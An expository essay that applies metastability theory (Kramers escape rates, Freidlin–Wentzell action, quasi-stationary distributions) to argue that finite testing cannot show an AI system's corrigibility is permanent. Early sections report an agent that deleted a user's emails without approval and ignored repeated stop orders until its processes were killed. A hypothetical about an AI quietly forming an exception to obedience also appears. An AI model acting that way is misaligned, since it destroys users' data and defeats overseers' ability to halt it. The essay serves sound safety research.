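# Metastability and the limits of finite testing for corrigible AI behaviour

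## What it means to call corrigible behaviour stable

In AI safety, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by those responsible for it. Developers want it because they expect to make mistakes, and if a system turns out to have the wrong goals, someone has to be able to stop and repair it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences.

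Those incentives arise because an agent usually achieves a goal better by continuing to pursue it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) therefore defines a goal as corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. Other definitions describe behaviour more directly. Nayebi (2026) restates five requirements from the original research, the first of which is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses the button. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forbids Claude to take actions that clearly and substantially undermine the company's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI.

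A disposition is more than a history of good conduct, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Calling the disposition stable adds the claim that it persists over time. Many physical systems stay near one state for a very long time, appear stable throughout, and then leave it. Physicists call these systems metastable. If an AI system's corrigible behaviour were metastable, a test that ended before the system stopped behaving corrigibly could give the same result as a test of a system that never stops.

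### An agent told to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that gives a language model tools, so that it can run commands as well as write text. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. She said the same workflow had behaved well on a small test inbox for weeks (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*).

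The agent started deleting emails from the real inbox. A screenshot on software developer Willison's blog shows the exchange that followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of which included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

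Yue blamed the size of the inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When that space fills up, the software compresses the earlier text and loses some of it, a step called compaction. In Yue's account, compaction removed her instruction to wait. This explanation may be incomplete. Yue had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. Losing the approval rule also does not by itself explain why four fresh messages had no effect. The agent later replied that it remembered the rule, but Yue had just repeated the rule in her question, so the reply does not show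 whether the rule had survived compaction.

Asking an agent to stop halfway through a task is about as simple a demand for corrigibility as anyone can make. Weeks of good behaviour had also encouraged trust in this agent (Yue said that she "got overconfident"). But the case is ambiguous evidence of metastability, because the inbox changed just before the failure and nobody knows whether the agent would ever have failed on the small one.

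### A marble on a washing machine

Suppose a marble lies in a saucer on top of a washing machine. Its state is its position and speed. Left alone, the marble rolls to the middle from any starting point inside the rim and rests there. The set of states from which it returns to the middle is its basin. When the machine runs, it shakes the saucer, and each shake is a disturbance.

After an ordinary shake, the marble settles within a second or two, which is its relaxation time. Rarely, perhaps after months of laundry, a run of shakes carries it over the rim and onto the floor. This is an escape, and the wait for it is the escape time. The marble's condition in the saucer is metastable when the relaxation time is far shorter than the typical escape time. Someone who watches for only an afternoon sees the marble settle back into the saucer after every shake.

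### Why corrigibility might have a basin

The idea that corrigibility has a basin of its own comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, used the word in a broad sense, for agents that help people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He had in mind an "act-based" agent, one that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Since the overseer prefers that the agent be correctable, such an agent switches off when someone presses the button, and needs no special machinery to make it do so. His argument for a basin is informal, but its steps are clear enough to set out:

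1. In general, an agent prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences. An agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would therefore pass the distortion on, and later agents might make it worse.
2. A corrigible agent prefers instead to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even where it does not yet share them perfectly itself.
3. It can do this with only approximate knowledge, because even a rough idea of what the overseer wants includes the fact that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.
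4. Agents that start with many different errors therefore move towards the same place, and developers need only get close enough.
5. The same tendency operates when AI systems design their successors: corrigible systems want to build more corrigible and more capable ones.

Christiano concluded that corrigibility marks out "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". He compared corrigible systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas others had imagined them on a balance beam.

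The argument depends mostly on the claim that approximate knowledge is enough. Christiano defended this claim on the grounds that the relevant predictions are easy. An agent hardly needs a detailed model of human values to predict that people want the off button to work, or that they do not want it to lie to them. But he said that this applies mostly to situations like those in training, and he set aside the question of whether the predictor itself is reliable. He also excluded agents that are corrigible only as a means to long-term values they share with the overseer. He thought a slight divergence in values would turn such an agent and its overseer into adversaries.

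He conceded, too, that some "small" perturbations in the space of possible minds would still push an agent out of the basin. Whether a change counts as small depends on how one measures it. Two systems may behave about equally corrigibly but have very different parameters, or the reverse. Harms, whose version of the claim comes next, has since accepted that the picture of a basin hides this difficulty. A commenter on Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) guessed that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. If so, testing many perturbations along a thick dimension would reveal little about the effect of a small one along a thin dimension.

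Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, keeps the idea of a basin of attraction but makes corrigibility the agent's only goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Corrigibility must be the only goal because any competing goal could give the agent a reason to resist shutdown or modification. An agent without such a reason does not protect its present goals, so Harms expects an almost-corrigible agent to help when its creators try to make it more corrigible, and expects repeated modification to make it truly corrigible. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, quotes and disputes this claim, arguing that testing and fixing will remove the detectable flaws and then stall before reaching the important ones.

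The pull back to the centre therefore depends partly on people outside the agent, who must notice the flaw and want to fix it. Whether the pull is strong enough is still a matter of argument. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal: no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it in practice.

Even if both men are right, knowing that a system is in a basin of attraction only lets us predict which way it moves when nothing disturbs it. We would still need to know how strong the disturbances are and how often one is strong enough to carry the system out, since a basin can be as shallow as a saucer.

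### States and disturbances in a language model

In Christiano's argument, the state is an agent's preferences, and time passes as the agent changes or as it designs its successors. "State" and "time" need different definitions for a language model in everyday use.

A language model reads its context, which contains its instructions and the conversation so far, and scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token at random, weighted by the scores, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. An agent also takes steps in which it runs a command and the output enters the context.

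The sampling temperature, T, sets how random the draw is. If token i has the score z(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T).

Suppose that only two tokens are possible after an order to stop. One begins a reply in which the agent complies, and the other begins a further command and scores five points lower. At a temperature of 1, the software draws the second token about once in 150 attempts. At 0.5 it does so about once in 22,000, and as the temperature approaches zero it almost always takes the higher-scoring token. If the second token is drawn, it stays in the context, and the model computes all its later scores from a text that includes it, so the effect may die away over the next few sentences or grow.

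A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during use. So if the model accepts correction at turn 1 and resists it at turn 200, the cause must be the accumulated text, the random draws, or the files and services an agent works with. Together these make up the state. A user's message or an unlucky draw can be a disturbance, and so can compaction, which replaces much of the state at once. Time is measured in tokens, turns or steps.

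A model could have a basin in this sense without having one in Christiano's sense, or the reverse. For example, its developers might find it easy to correct through further training, even though a single long conversation could still lead it away from corrigible behaviour. Most of the escapes that researchers have measured in language models happen within conversations, and most concern a model's persona, safety or consistency, so they bear on corrigibility only by analogy.

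### Three readings of "robustly corrigible"

Christiano wrote that a benign act-based agent will be "robustly corrigible" if its overseers want it to be. That phrase can carry at least these meanings:

- Permanence: the system never leaves the basin, however long it runs.
- Recovery: after a small disturbance, the system returns to its settled behaviour.
- Record: the system has not left the basin so far.

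Let τ be the time at which the system first stops behaving corrigibly. Permanence is the claim that τ is infinite. Observing no departure up to time t shows only that τ is greater than t. Recovery is the claim that the effects of a single push die away if the push is below some size, which is not a claim about τ.

Recovery does not imply permanence. The marble recovers from every spin of the machine until one throws it out. A clean record does not imply recovery either, because the system may never have been disturbed. A marble on a flat table in a quiet room stays still, but the first touch will send it rolling. If Christiano's argument succeeds, it establishes recovery for the agents he describes. He clearly did not think permanence followed, since he also advised developers to avoid problems that could kick a system out of the basin.

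If a tester interrupts an agent at 500 different points in its work and it halts every time, she has observed a record of 500 halts. She has also sampled recovery, because each interruption disturbed the agent and she saw what it did next, but only for the kinds and sizes of disturbance she chose. Yue's weeks with the small inbox, for example, included no disturbance as large as the real one. The tester has not observed permanence, which concerns everything that happens after the test ends. A system with a short working life may not need permanence, but a claim that it is stable should then state the period covered.

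### A late escape

In an online discussion of the basin claim, one commenter told a story about how corrigibility might end. An AI starts out corrigible and tries to do what its supervisor wants. It keeps studying psychology to serve her better, and realises how much she cares about her best friend. Later it reads a book that argues that when she empathises with the friend, a small copy of him exists in her mind. The AI has an instinct to adopt her attitudes, so it begins to care about the friend on its own account. Then it considers what it would do if she ever tried to hurt him. It resolves to help her in every case but that one, which will probably never come up, and by making this exception it stops being corrigible.

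The commenter admitted that this was an argument from a made-up, anthropomorphic story, and added that the original case for the basin seemed to be one too. Another participant replied that an intelligent agent can keep its goals stable, so such drift is a failure of capability and should become rarer as systems improve. The commenter answered that an AI might become dangerous before it becomes good enough at keeping its goals stable, but neither side had evidence about which would happen first.

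The story illustrates timing regardless of who was right. The AI would pass an honest test of obedience at any point before it formed the exception. It would probably pass afterwards too, perhaps for years, since an ordinary test would not involve the friend. Unlike the AI in the story, a model with fixed weights does not learn as it goes, but an agent built on one could presumably acquire an exception in much the same way by writing notes to itself and reading them back. A late escape requires no concealment, since the system may have no plan to misbehave and may not know that anyone is testing it.

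## How small random disturbances carry a system out of its basin

The marble leaves its saucer when several ordinary shakes in a row happen to push it the same way. In simple systems, physicists and mathematicians can calculate how long such a run takes to occur. The standard example is a particle moving along a line.

### A particle in a double well

Let x be the particle's position and U(x) the height of the ground at x. The particle obeys

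dx = −U′(x) dt + √(2D) dW, with U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2.

Here dx is the change in position during a short time dt. U′(x) is the slope of the ground, and the minus sign means the particle moves downhill, faster where the ground is steeper. The term dW is a random kick, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier kicks. D is the strength of the noise. This particle has no momentum (a bead in honey is a close approximation), so its position fully describes its state, whereas the marble's state also included its speed.

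The ground is shaped like a rounded W. It has low points at x = −1 and x = 1, both at height −1/4, and a hilltop between them at x = 0, at height 0. Each side of the hilltop is a basin. A particle that starts at −1 must climb 1/4 to leave its basin, so the barrier, written ΔU, is 1/4.

The curvature U″(x), which measures how sharply the ground bends, determines how fast the particle recovers from a small push. At either low point the curvature is 2, so without noise a small displacement shrinks in proportion to exp(−2t), and 37% of it remains after 0.5 time units. This relaxation time, 1/U″(min) = 0.5, does not depend on D. With noise, the particle jitters around the low point, typically at a distance of about √(D/2). At D = 0.05 that distance is 0.16, less than a sixth of the distance to the hilltop.

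### The mean escape time

For weak noise, the mean time to get from one low point to the other is approximately

2π / √(U″(min) · |U″(top)|) · exp(ΔU/D).

This is the one-dimensional Eyring–Kramers formula, as stated in *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011). The exponential factor depends on the ratio of the barrier height to the noise strength. Over a very long run, the time the particle spends near each position is proportional to exp(−U/D), so it spends less time near the hilltop than near the low point by a factor of exp(ΔU/D). Berglund's proof sketch divides time into stretches and treats each as an attempt to leave. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of about exp(−ΔU/D), so the particle needs about exp(ΔU/D) attempts on average.

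The factor in front sets the timescale, and here it equals 2π/√2, or about 4.4. A gently curved bottom lengthens the wait because the particle has more room to move there. A gently curved top also lengthens it, because the particle lingers near the top and often slides back. A particle that reaches the exact top falls back half the time, so the mean time to reach the top is half the mean time to reach the other well.

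| Noise D | exp(ΔU/D) | Mean escape time | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 148 | about 660 | 0.5 |
| 0.025 | 22,000 | about 98,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.0125 | 485 million | about 2 billion | 0.5 |

If the time unit were a second, these waits would be 11 minutes, 27 hours and 68 years. Each halving of the noise squares the exponential factor but does not change the relaxation time. The formula is a good approximation. In one dimension, the mean escape time can also be written exactly as an integral, which gives about 730 at D = 0.05, a tenth more than the formula. The relative error shrinks as the noise falls.

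The exponential dependence on ΔU/D is Arrhenius's law, which researchers have since measured in language models too.

### What a quick recovery measures

Changing one coefficient makes the ground x⁴/2 − x²/2. The low points move in to about ±0.71 and the barrier falls to 1/8. The curvatures stay at 2 at the bottom and −1 at the top, so the relaxation time is still 0.5, and a tester who nudged the particle by 0.05 and timed its return could barely tell this well from the original. But the mean escape time falls from 98,000 to about 660 at D = 0.025, and from 2 billion to about 98,000 at D = 0.0125.

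The speed at which a particle recovers from small pushes measures the curvature at the bottom of the basin. The escape time depends mostly on the height of the barrier, which can't be inferred from that curvature because the slope between the bottom and the top can take almost any shape. Recovery from a larger push is more informative because it shows that the edge of the basin lies further out in that direction, but it doesn't show how high the edge is. Similarly, an agent that promptly returns to compliant behaviour after a mildly hostile message has shown fast recovery, which is little evidence of how rarely an unlucky run of messages would carry it away from that behaviour.

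Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, describes a system that sooner leaves the state in which it recovers faster. The system is a consumer and the resource it eats, modelled in a form that ecologists use for plankton, and it has two stable states, A and B. After a small disturbance, the slowest part of the recovery is about twice as fast in B (a rate of 0.093) as in A (0.047). In a long simulation with noise, the system nevertheless spent over 64% of its time near A and about 36% near B. Because it alternated between the two states, its average stay near A was almost twice as long. Yan had to use fairly strong noise to see enough transitions, so the shares indicate which state is harder to leave but not how much the barriers differ.

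With three or more states, the share of time a system spends in each state may not show which is hardest to leave. In another of Yan's examples, which has three states, the system rarely enters the state with the highest barrier, so at low noise it spends most of its time in a different one. A state must be both hard to leave and easy to reach for the system to spend most of its time there in the long run.

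### Every route out has a cost

Around 1970 the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell generalised Arrhenius's law by assigning a cost to every path the particle might take. At each moment, compare the particle's velocity v with the velocity the slope alone would give it, which is −U′(x). The noise has to supply the difference. The cost S of a path adds up the squares of those differences:

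S = ¼ ∫ (v + U′(x))² dt.

At low noise, the probability that the particle follows a given path is roughly exp(−S/D). Sliding downhill adds nothing to S, while climbing increases it. Standing still on a slope also increases S, because the noise must keep cancelling the pull.

Berglund sets out the algebra that identifies the most likely way up, which is the path with the least action. The squared term equals (v − U′(x))² + 4U′(x)v. Along any path from the low point to the top, the last part contributes exactly ΔU to the action, however fast or slowly the particle goes. The other part can only add to the action, and it vanishes when v = U′(x), so the particle climbs at each point as fast as it would slide down from there. The most likely escape is thus the slide down in reverse, and its action is ΔU, which gives Arrhenius's exponent again. Climbing from −1 to the top at constant speed in one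 time unit would have an action of 0.39 instead of 0.25. At D = 0.0125, that makes it about 100,000 times less likely than the most likely climb.

The noise level also affects which exit the particle takes. Suppose a basin has two exits that differ only in barrier height, 0.25 for one and 0.30 for the other. The particle uses the lower exit about 2.7 times as often as the higher one at D = 0.05, and about 55 times as often at D = 0.0125. As the noise goes to zero, nearly every escape passes close to the lowest point on the edge of the basin.

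Because real noise is never zero, the width of an exit also matters. If the extra width of the higher-barrier exit in this example makes escapes through it ten times as frequent, they outnumber escapes through the lower-barrier exit by almost four to one at D = 0.05. At D = 0.0125, the lower-barrier exit leads by more than five to one. An escape rate measured at high noise may therefore describe a route that hardly matters at low noise, so extrapolating from it is risky. Yan cites a case from fluid dynamics, the onset of turbulence between two sliding plates, where the observed route is not the one with the lowest barrier.

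### Systems with no energy function

So far, the force on the particle has been the slope of a landscape. A force in one dimension can always be described this way, but with more variables it usually cannot. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) calls systems that can be described this way "a very special situation". For example, if a wind circulates around a hill, a walker who goes round with it gains energy on every lap. No map of heights can account for that gain, because each lap ends at the height where it began.

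The Freidlin–Wentzell action is defined even for a system with no energy landscape, because it only compares the system's actual velocity with the velocity it would have without noise. The least action needed to reach a point from the settled state is the point's quasi-potential, which takes the place of height in a landscape. The barrier is the lowest quasi-potential on the edge of the basin, and at low noise the mean escape time grows as exp(barrier/D), where D is the noise strength.

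The barrier in this wider sense depends on both the system and its noise. If the kicks are stronger in one direction than in another, escape along the stronger direction becomes easier. A different kind of disturbance can therefore lower the barrier even if the system stays the same.

Yan also works through a model by Robert Maier and Daniel Stein that adds a second coordinate, y, to the double well. Without noise the particle's velocity is

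x − x³ − (β + 1)xy² in the x direction, and −(1 + x²)y in the y direction.

On the line y = 0, this system is the same as the earlier double well. The number β controls a rotational part of the force, which is not the slope of any landscape and is absent at β = 0. Changing β does not move the settled points or the pass between them. It also does not affect recovery from small pushes, since the relaxation time at both settled points is 0.5 in every direction for every β. The action of a path measures how unlikely noise is to push the system along it, and for the straight path to the pass it is always 1/4. Up to β = 3, the straight path has the lowest action. Above 3, the path with the lowest action bends away from the line on the way up and has an action below 1/4, so escapes become exponentially more frequent at low noise. A tester who tried only small pushes would find the same settled points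 and the same recovery time at every β. Watching the system return would not show her the escape route either, because above β = 3 the particle leaves by one route and returns by another.

Nobody has an energy function for a language model in conversation, so this general version applies, but only loosely. A model's state changes by whole tokens, and Yan shows that for systems that move in jumps, a bell-curve approximation underestimates the probability of fast excursions. The basic theory also assumes that disturbances are small and that the rules of motion stay fixed. Compaction is not a small disturbance, and moving Yue's agent to the larger inbox was more like changing the rules of motion than disturbing the agent's state.

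### From chemical reactions to metastable states

Arrhenius's law began in chemistry, as a relation between temperature and the speed of a reaction. Jacobus van 't Hoff proposed it and Svante Arrhenius gave it a physical justification in the 1880s. Temperature corresponds to D, and the barrier is the energy that molecules need to react. Henry Eyring and Hendrik Kramers later worked out the factor in front of the exponential.

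Kramers (1940), in *Brownian motion in a field of force and the diffusion model*, treated the reacting molecule as a particle caught in a "potential hole" and kicked about by the surrounding fluid. His calculation relies on a separation of timescales, with particles near the bottom reaching thermal equilibrium long before an appreciable number escape. He also found that raising the viscosity slows escape in a thick fluid, because it slows all movement, while lowering it slows escape in a very thin fluid, because the kicks become too weak to keep supplying particles with enough energy to cross. The formula for the double well applies to the thick-fluid case. Mathematicians did not fully prove it in more than one dimension until 2004, and *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) reports that they have since extended the proofs well beyond systems with an energy function.

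Physicists who studied liquids and vapours came to the subject from another side. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point, and a vapour can stay a vapour when it ought to condense. Penrose and Lebowitz (1971), in *Rigorous Treatment of Metastable States in the van der Waals-Maxwell Theory*, complained that existing theories of such states never made clear which exact quantity they were approximating, and pointed to a dispute over a factor of 10¹⁷ in the rate at which droplets form in a vapour. They characterised a metastable state by three properties:

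- Only one thermodynamic phase is present, for example all liquid and no ice.
- A system that starts in the state probably takes a long time to get out.
- Once out, it is unlikely to return.

*Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (Bianchi and Gaudillière, 2011) illustrates metastable states with freezing fog. The droplets stay liquid until they hit the ground or a tree. They then turn to hard rime, which does not melt until the temperature or pressure changes.

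The double well satisfies the long-wait criterion at low noise but not the no-return criterion. Its two sides are equally deep, so a particle that crosses at D = 0.025 comes back after another 98,000 time units on average. Penrose and Lebowitz gave only weak support for the no-return criterion. To estimate the chance of return, they assumed that a system that had just left was no more likely to go back than one that had never been near, an assumption they called "dubious", at least in the short run.

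The chance of return matters in practice for corrigibility. An agent that ignores one order to stop but obeys the next is a smaller problem than one that keeps refusing, though both have left the settled behaviour. The definition used for the marble covers both agents because it sets no condition on return. The wait before leaving can be long even without a barrier. A particle wandering in a flat, walled chamber with one tiny hole can take a very long time to get out, although nothing pushes it back.

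## Why a metastable system looks stationary until it leaves

At D = 0.025, the particle in the double well jitters around its low point for about 98,000 time units on average before it escapes. A plot of its positions over the first thousand time units would show a hump centred close to −1, and a plot of the next thousand would almost always show much the same hump. A random process is stationary when the probability of finding it in each state does not change with time. The particle's process looks stationary for nearly all the time before the escape, but it isn't, because over a very long run the particle spends half its time on the other side of the hill.

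### What the survivors have in common

If we start many independent copies of a system inside the basin and discard each copy when it escapes, the number of remaining copies falls. In many systems, though, the fraction of remaining copies in each state soon stops changing. These fixed fractions are the quasi-stationary distribution, ν.

More exactly, let X_t be a system's state at time t and A any set of states in the basin. A distribution ν is quasi-stationary if, for every t and A,

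P_ν(X_t ∈ A | no escape by t) = ν(A),

where the subscript means that the starting state is a random draw from ν.

The idea comes from the study of populations that are bound to die out. In their survey *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, Méléard and Villemonais (2011) trace it to Yaglom's work on a model that Galton and Watson devised to study the extinction of aristocratic surnames. If each bearer of a name has on average fewer than one child who carries it on, every name eventually disappears. But Yaglom proved in 1947 that if a name has lasted for many generations, the number of people who bear it follows a fixed distribution.

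Penrose and Lebowitz described a metastable state differently, by taking the distribution the system would have in the very long run and keeping only the part inside the basin. In the double well, the result differs from ν near the hilltop, where ν is thinner because copies that get that far tend to leave. Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2014) proved in *Conditioned, quasi-stationary, restricted measures and escape from metastable states* that the difference becomes negligible when a system settles quickly and escapes slowly.

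### Why past survival does not change the hazard

Suppose a system starts from ν, and let g(t) be the probability that it has not escaped by time t. To last until t + s it must first last until t, which has probability g(t). If it does, its state at time t again follows ν, by the definition. Its prospects are then the same as at the start, so it lasts a further s with probability g(s). Therefore

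g(t + s) = g(t) · g(s).

Since g starts at 1 and falls towards 0, it can satisfy this equation only if it is an exponential. For some positive number λ,

P_ν(no escape by t) = e^(−λt).

The mean escape time is 1/λ. In discrete time, by the same argument, the probability of surviving n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. Here h = 1 − e^(−λ) is the hazard, the probability that the system escapes in the next step if it hasn't escaped already.

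This law is memoryless. A system that has already lasted for t survives a further s with probability e^(−λ(t+s)) / e^(−λt) = e^(−λs), the same as a new one. A system that has gone a year without escaping is therefore no safer than a new one and no closer to escaping. Escape times also vary widely. Half of all systems escape before 69% of the mean time has passed, 37% outlast the mean, and about 5% escape in the first twentieth of it. So even someone who knew λ exactly could say little about when a particular system would escape.

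The hazard is constant for an observer who knows the escape rate λ and has learned only that the system has not yet escaped. If she does not know λ, long survival is evidence that lowers her estimate of λ but does not change λ itself. If she can see the system's current state, she may be able to tell when escape has become more likely.

Demographers have seen the same effect. Greenwood and Irwin observed in 1939 that the risk of dying sometimes levels off with age, although demographers long assumed that it rises exponentially. Méléard and Villemonais show that the death rate in a model approaches a constant whenever the distribution of the survivors settles. An individual's vitality can go up and down in such a model, and frail individuals are more likely to die than healthy ones. The average risk stays level because as frail individuals die, others weaken and take their place.

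### A chain with three states

Suppose that someone repeatedly tells an agent to stop, and count each order as one step. In its normal state the agent halts at once. In a strained state it still halts, but argues first. Once it has escaped, it refuses for good. The probabilities are invented:

| Current state | Next: normal | Next: strained | Next: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
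| Strained | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

Let m₁ and m₂ be the mean numbers of steps to escape from the normal and the strained state. Each equals one step plus the mean time remaining after it:

m₁ = 1 + 0.99m₁ + 0.01m₂

m₂ = 1 + 0.5m₁ + 0.499m₂

The first equation gives m₁ = 100 + m₂. Substituting this into the second gives 0.001m₂ = 51, so m₂ = 51,000 and m₁ = 51,100. An agent that is already arguing therefore takes nearly as long, on average, to leave the metastable state as one that is not.

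Counting visits to the strained state shows why. The agent stays normal for 100 steps on average and then strained for about two. It returns from the strained state to normal 500 times for every time it escapes. It therefore makes 501 visits on average, about one every 102 steps, so the average time to escape is again about 51,100 steps.

Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability*, describe escape in general as many failed excursions followed by a successful one. Each failure leaves no trace in the system, so every excursion has the same small chance of success. This makes the escape time very nearly exponentially distributed.

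An agent that starts in the normal state has about a 98% chance of not escaping within 1,000 steps. A record of that length contains about ten visits to the strained state on average, so a tester would see the agent argue occasionally but halt every time.

### Settling quickly and escaping slowly

Among agents that have not escaped, the starting state soon ceases to matter. This is the share that are strained after a given number of steps:

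| Steps | Started normal | Started strained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Both columns approach the quasi-stationary distribution, in which 98.04% of the survivors are normal and 1.96% are strained. The hazard is then 0.0196 × 0.001, or about one in 51,100 per step. The hazard starts below this level for agents that begin normal and far above it for those that begin strained, and it levels off within about ten steps.

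The four transition probabilities between the normal and strained states determine how fast the system settles and how fast agents escape. Any starting distribution splits into two parts, and each step multiplies the first by 0.99998 and the second by 0.489. These factors are the eigenvalues of the two-by-two table of probabilities, the solutions of r² − 1.489r + 0.48901 = 0. The first part has the proportions of ν and shrinks slowly as agents escape the basin. The second part carries the influence of the starting state, and less than a thousandth of it is left after ten steps.

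Among systems that have not yet escaped, the influence of the starting state fades at a rate set by the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. Each step multiplies that influence by 0.489/0.99998, or about 0.489. The relaxation time is therefore 1.4 steps, far shorter than the mean escape time of 51,100 steps. If the second eigenvalue were 0.9999, the ratio would be 0.99992 and the relaxation time 12,500 steps, so many systems would escape before settling.

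Méléard and Villemonais computed the rates of settling and extinction for a population capped at 100, in which each individual dies at a rate of 1. At a birth rate of 0.9 per individual, the survivors settle at a rate of 0.102 and the population dies out at a rate of 0.100, so it is not metastable. At a birth rate of 1.1, the settling rate is almost the same, 0.103, but the extinction rate is 0.0000584, about 1,700 times lower. As with the double well, the two cases can hardly be told apart by their speed of recovery.

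The starting size still matters at a birth rate of 1.1. A population of 100 gets close to the quasi-stationary distribution almost at once, but a population founded by a single individual has about a 91% chance of dying out before the distribution among survivors gets close to it. Applying the long-run hazard from the start would badly overestimate that population's chance of survival.

A constant hazard does not make a state metastable either. Méléard and Villemonais also consider a population whose size fluctuates until a catastrophe wipes it out. Catastrophes come at the same rate whatever the size, so the extinction time is exactly exponential from any starting size. In one of their simulations, the population size settled toward its quasi-stationary distribution at a rate of 0.098, while catastrophes came at a rate of 0.5, so only about one population in three million lasted long enough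 to come near that distribution.

### What a single run looks like

A quasi-stationary distribution describes many copies of a system, but someone who tests one system sees a single path. Cassandro, Galves and colleagues (1984), in *Metastable behavior of stochastic dynamics*, proposed to characterise metastability by the statistics of such a path. In the pathwise approach, the observer picks a measurable quantity f and averages it along the path over a window of length θ:

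A(t) = (1/θ) ∫ f(X_s) ds, for s from t to t + θ.

The window must be long enough to average out the jitter and much shorter than the mean escape time. The theory then requires that, with very high probability, the average stays close to one value in every window that ends before the transition, and close to the new state's value once the transition is over. The transition time divided by its mean should also approach an exponential distribution. Bianchi, Gaudillière and Milanesi (2018) restate these conditions in *On soft capacities, quasi-stationary distributions and the pathwise approach to metastability* and describe such a transition as "both late and abrupt".

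In the three-state chain, f could be 1 when the agent is strained and 0 when it is normal. A window of 1,000 steps then contains about 20 strained steps on average, and usually between 5 and 35. The last window before an escape contains only about two more than usual, too few to stand out.

Cassandro and colleagues proved their result for a simplified magnet and for the contact process, a model of infection. In the contact process, individuals stand in a row, and each infected one recovers at a rate of 1 and can infect its neighbours. In an endless row, the infection can last for ever if it spreads fast enough. In a finite row it must die out, because eventually everyone happens to recover before infecting anyone else. Until then, averages over time look like those of an infection that lasts. The original proof needed a high infection rate. Others extended it to every rate at which an endless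 row can sustain the infection, as Pentón Machado (2019) recounts in *Metastability for the contact process with two types of particles and priorities*.

Pentón Machado adds a second species, with each species favoured on its own half of the row. The two coexist for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the row. Then one dies out, and the other settles into a new metastable state. A system that leaves one metastable state can therefore enter another that also looks permanent.

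Galves, Olivieri and Vares (1987) studied the double well at low noise in *Metastability for a Class of Dynamical Systems Subject to Small Random Perturbations*. They proved that, on the timescale of the escapes, the moving average along a path behaves like a process that stays at one value and then jumps to another.

Bianchi and colleagues illustrate an abrupt exit with a magnet simulated as a 256 by 256 grid of tiny magnets, which all start pointing down in a weak upward field. Small patches of up-pointing magnets appear and vanish. After about 15,000 time units, one patch grows past a critical size, and it takes over the whole grid in about 2,000 more. While the patch spreads, the grid looks like neither its old state nor its new one, so the exit is abrupt only compared with the wait before it.

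Averaging over many systems would hide this abruptness. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of the three-state agent and plots the share of orders they obey. The curve declines smoothly and passes 50% after about 35,400 steps, when half the copies obey every order and the rest obey none. A thousand agents that each gradually became less obedient could produce the same curve. Bianchi and colleagues make this point about mean values in general. The developer would have to follow individual runs to tell the two cases apart.

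The pathwise approach describes how a system escapes, but its estimates of the escape time can be far off. *A Martingale approach to metastability* contrasts it with methods based on potential theory, which give precise formulas for the mean escape time but do not describe the typical escape route. The standard account of these methods, Bovier and den Hollander's *Metastability* (2015), treats reversible processes, whose long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards in time.

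### When the results hold

The derivation of the exponential law assumed that the future depends on the past only through the present state, which is called the Markov property, and that the probabilities of moving between states do not change with time. A description of the state that leaves something out can lose the Markov property. If the three-state agent also became more likely to escape with each argument it had, its state would have to include the number of past arguments as well as whether it was "normal" or "strained".

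A quasi-stationary distribution must also exist. Exactly one exists if the number of states is finite and there is some length of time after which a system that started in any unescaped state could be in any other. With infinitely many states, there may be none or infinitely many. Méléard and Villemonais give the example of a walker who takes random steps along a row of sites that ends on one side only, and who dies at the same constant rate at every site. His survival time is exponential, but the longer he survives, the further from the end he tends to be, so the distribution of his position, given that he has survived, never settles. An agent that kept adding to its notes without limit might behave similarly.

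Finally, the timescales must be far enough apart. Fernandez and colleagues state this as three conditions on a trap, which has a set of states at its bottom:

- From any starting state, the system soon reaches either the bottom or the outside.
- From the bottom, it takes much longer than that to get out.
- Once at the bottom, it loses the influence of its exact starting state long before it escapes.

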